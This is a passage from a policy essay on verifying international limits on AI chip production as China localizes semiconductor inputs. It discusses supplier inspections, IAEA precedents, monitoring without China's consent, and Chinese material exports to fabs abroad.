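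*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests chip design software as another point of control. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate this business, and they could work with inspectors to limit who uses their tools. Designers also need a kit of rules and models specific to the fab that will make their chip. Records of who uses the software and kits could remain useful even if China no longer imported any chemicals, but inspectors could detect new designs from them more readily than continued production of an old one.

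As long as China must import even one essential input, outsiders can put some upper limit on hidden production, so verification depends on the input that is hardest to replace. In practice, that limit may become too loose to be useful well before the last import stops.

### Inspecting Chinese suppliers

If China joined a treaty, inspectors could count materials inside the country instead of at the border. China could declare its main makers of wafers, resists and other selected inputs, and inspectors could compare what these companies ship with what declared fabs receive. Suppose a resist maker ships 1,000 gallons a month and its customers record receiving only 960. The missing 40 gallons, or about 150 litres, would be more than the hypothetical fab uses.

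Inspection could even make localized inputs more informative than imported ones. In the earlier example, silicon wafers were useless as a limit because outsiders had to assume that domestic suppliers might be providing as many as 160,000 a month. If inspectors found that those suppliers had delivered 62,000, the country's total supply, including imports, would have been 102,000 wafers, compared with the 100,000 it declared. It could have hidden at most 2,000, a tighter limit than the imported resist gave.

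Baker suggests that inspectors could monitor purchases at fabs and perhaps install cameras or watch the exits at suppliers in especially concentrated industries. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would go further in one respect, halting AI chip production at any facility that inspectors could not monitor. The draft leaves its key inputs largely undefined, so negotiators would have to add the materials they wanted to track.

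The main risk is that an undeclared fab would buy from an undeclared supplier. Hiding two plants is harder than hiding one, but a chemical plant that serves a single small fab could be small too. Inspectors who checked only the declared suppliers could find that all the accounts balance and still miss both plants.

The IAEA made this mistake in its standard agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which, according to Baker, concentrated on sites that governments had declared. Experts think the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret sites and believed a self-contained nuclear fuel cycle would be too difficult for most countries to build. The second belief closely resembles today's confidence that nobody could build a covert chip supply chain. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities under these agreements without the IAEA noticing. Iraq came close to making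 nuclear weapons, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and outsiders found out only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

The IAEA then negotiated stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols. Countries that accept one have to declare uranium mines and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, even though those factories handle no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit almost any location. An equivalent chip treaty would require countries to declare materials plants and toolmakers from the start and give inspectors access to undeclared sites. Adding these powers later would be slow, as it has been for the IAEA, because each country had to ratify its own Additional Protocol and many still haven't.

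Even wide access can leave inspectors unsure whether a country has declared everything. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted its strongest inspections had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

China would also have to agree to inspections beyond declared sites. Under the draft treaty, inspections of suspicious sites need approval from a council that generally acts by consensus. The United States and China would be its first two members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory unless another article makes an exception.

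Companies would object too. Baker found that countries resisted nuclear inspections most at the stages of production they led. Large uranium and thorium producers opposed checks on mining, and Japan pressed for strict secrecy rules for inspectors. Resist makers guard their recipes at least as closely, but inspectors would only need to know how much resist left the plant and where it went. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral outside verifiers and ways to share data without exposing trade secrets. These are meant to show that nobody has tampered with a chip, but they could probably handle delivery records too.

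### Monitoring without China's consent

Localization would weaken input-based verification more if China stayed outside a treaty. Other governments could not audit Chinese suppliers or visit Chinese fabs, and company filings would be too coarse and too easy to censor to replace import records. Those governments would still have satellites, intercepted communications, informants and the records of any remaining foreign suppliers.

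Those methods may matter more than materials. A fab is a large building with heavy power and water supplies, and it takes years to build and equip. Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert production of frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would need such a large and complex fab. Even if that changed, they expect governments would lose the ability to find hidden data centres before they lost the ability to find hidden fabs. They do not model how the United States and China would check each other, the case in which domestic suppliers matter most.

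Purchase records are often most useful for testing a suspicion that began elsewhere. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a common mineral that can be used in radiation shielding. Syria later told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria had stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, which the IAEA concluded had very likely been an undeclared reactor. The barite purchases made Syria's explanation harder to believe, although they had not led anyone to the site.

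A domestic purchase would have left no foreign shipping documents to contradict the official account. Such documents are probably the most important evidence that other governments would lose in China. They might still find a suspicious building, but would have less evidence to show countries that didn't trust their intelligence agencies.

### Chinese supplies for fabs in other countries

Localization also creates new flows of materials from China to other countries. Chinese companies already export wafers, gases, acids and sputtering targets. As their products improve, a country that wanted a fab outside the treaty could buy more of what it needed from China and less from Japan or the United States.

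*The Closing Window* recommends sending chipmaking equipment only to places likely to comply with later verification. This works while the governments that control the best equipment agree on who qualifies. If China were outside the treaty, it could supply buyers that those governments had refused, and the treaty's members would not see records of the sales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly argues that existing export controls rely on governments to detect goods diverted through third countries but don't give them the means to do it.

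The draft treaty would by default deny chipmaking equipment to countries that hadn't joined. It has no equally explicit rule for resist, precursors or wafers. If China joined, a rule requiring members to report exports of a few such materials would be easy to add.

This route is mostly a future concern. There is no public evidence that Chinese suppliers are supporting an undeclared fab abroad. Besides materials, a country would need lithography machines, experienced engineers and a reliable source of spare parts. Chinese toolmakers can't yet offer a complete set of machines for advanced chips, so a buyer would still have to deal with ASML or Nikon for the hardest steps.

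Input-based verification should also work better in most of these countries than in China, because they have little lawful demand that could mask an undeclared fab's purchases. The hypothetical fab's annual 1,440 litres of ArF resist are too little to stand out among China's purchases. In a country with no declared advanced fab, even a tenth of that would need an explanation, provided that the exporter reported the sale. As more of the exporters become Chinese, the method will depend increasingly on China's willingness to report its sales.
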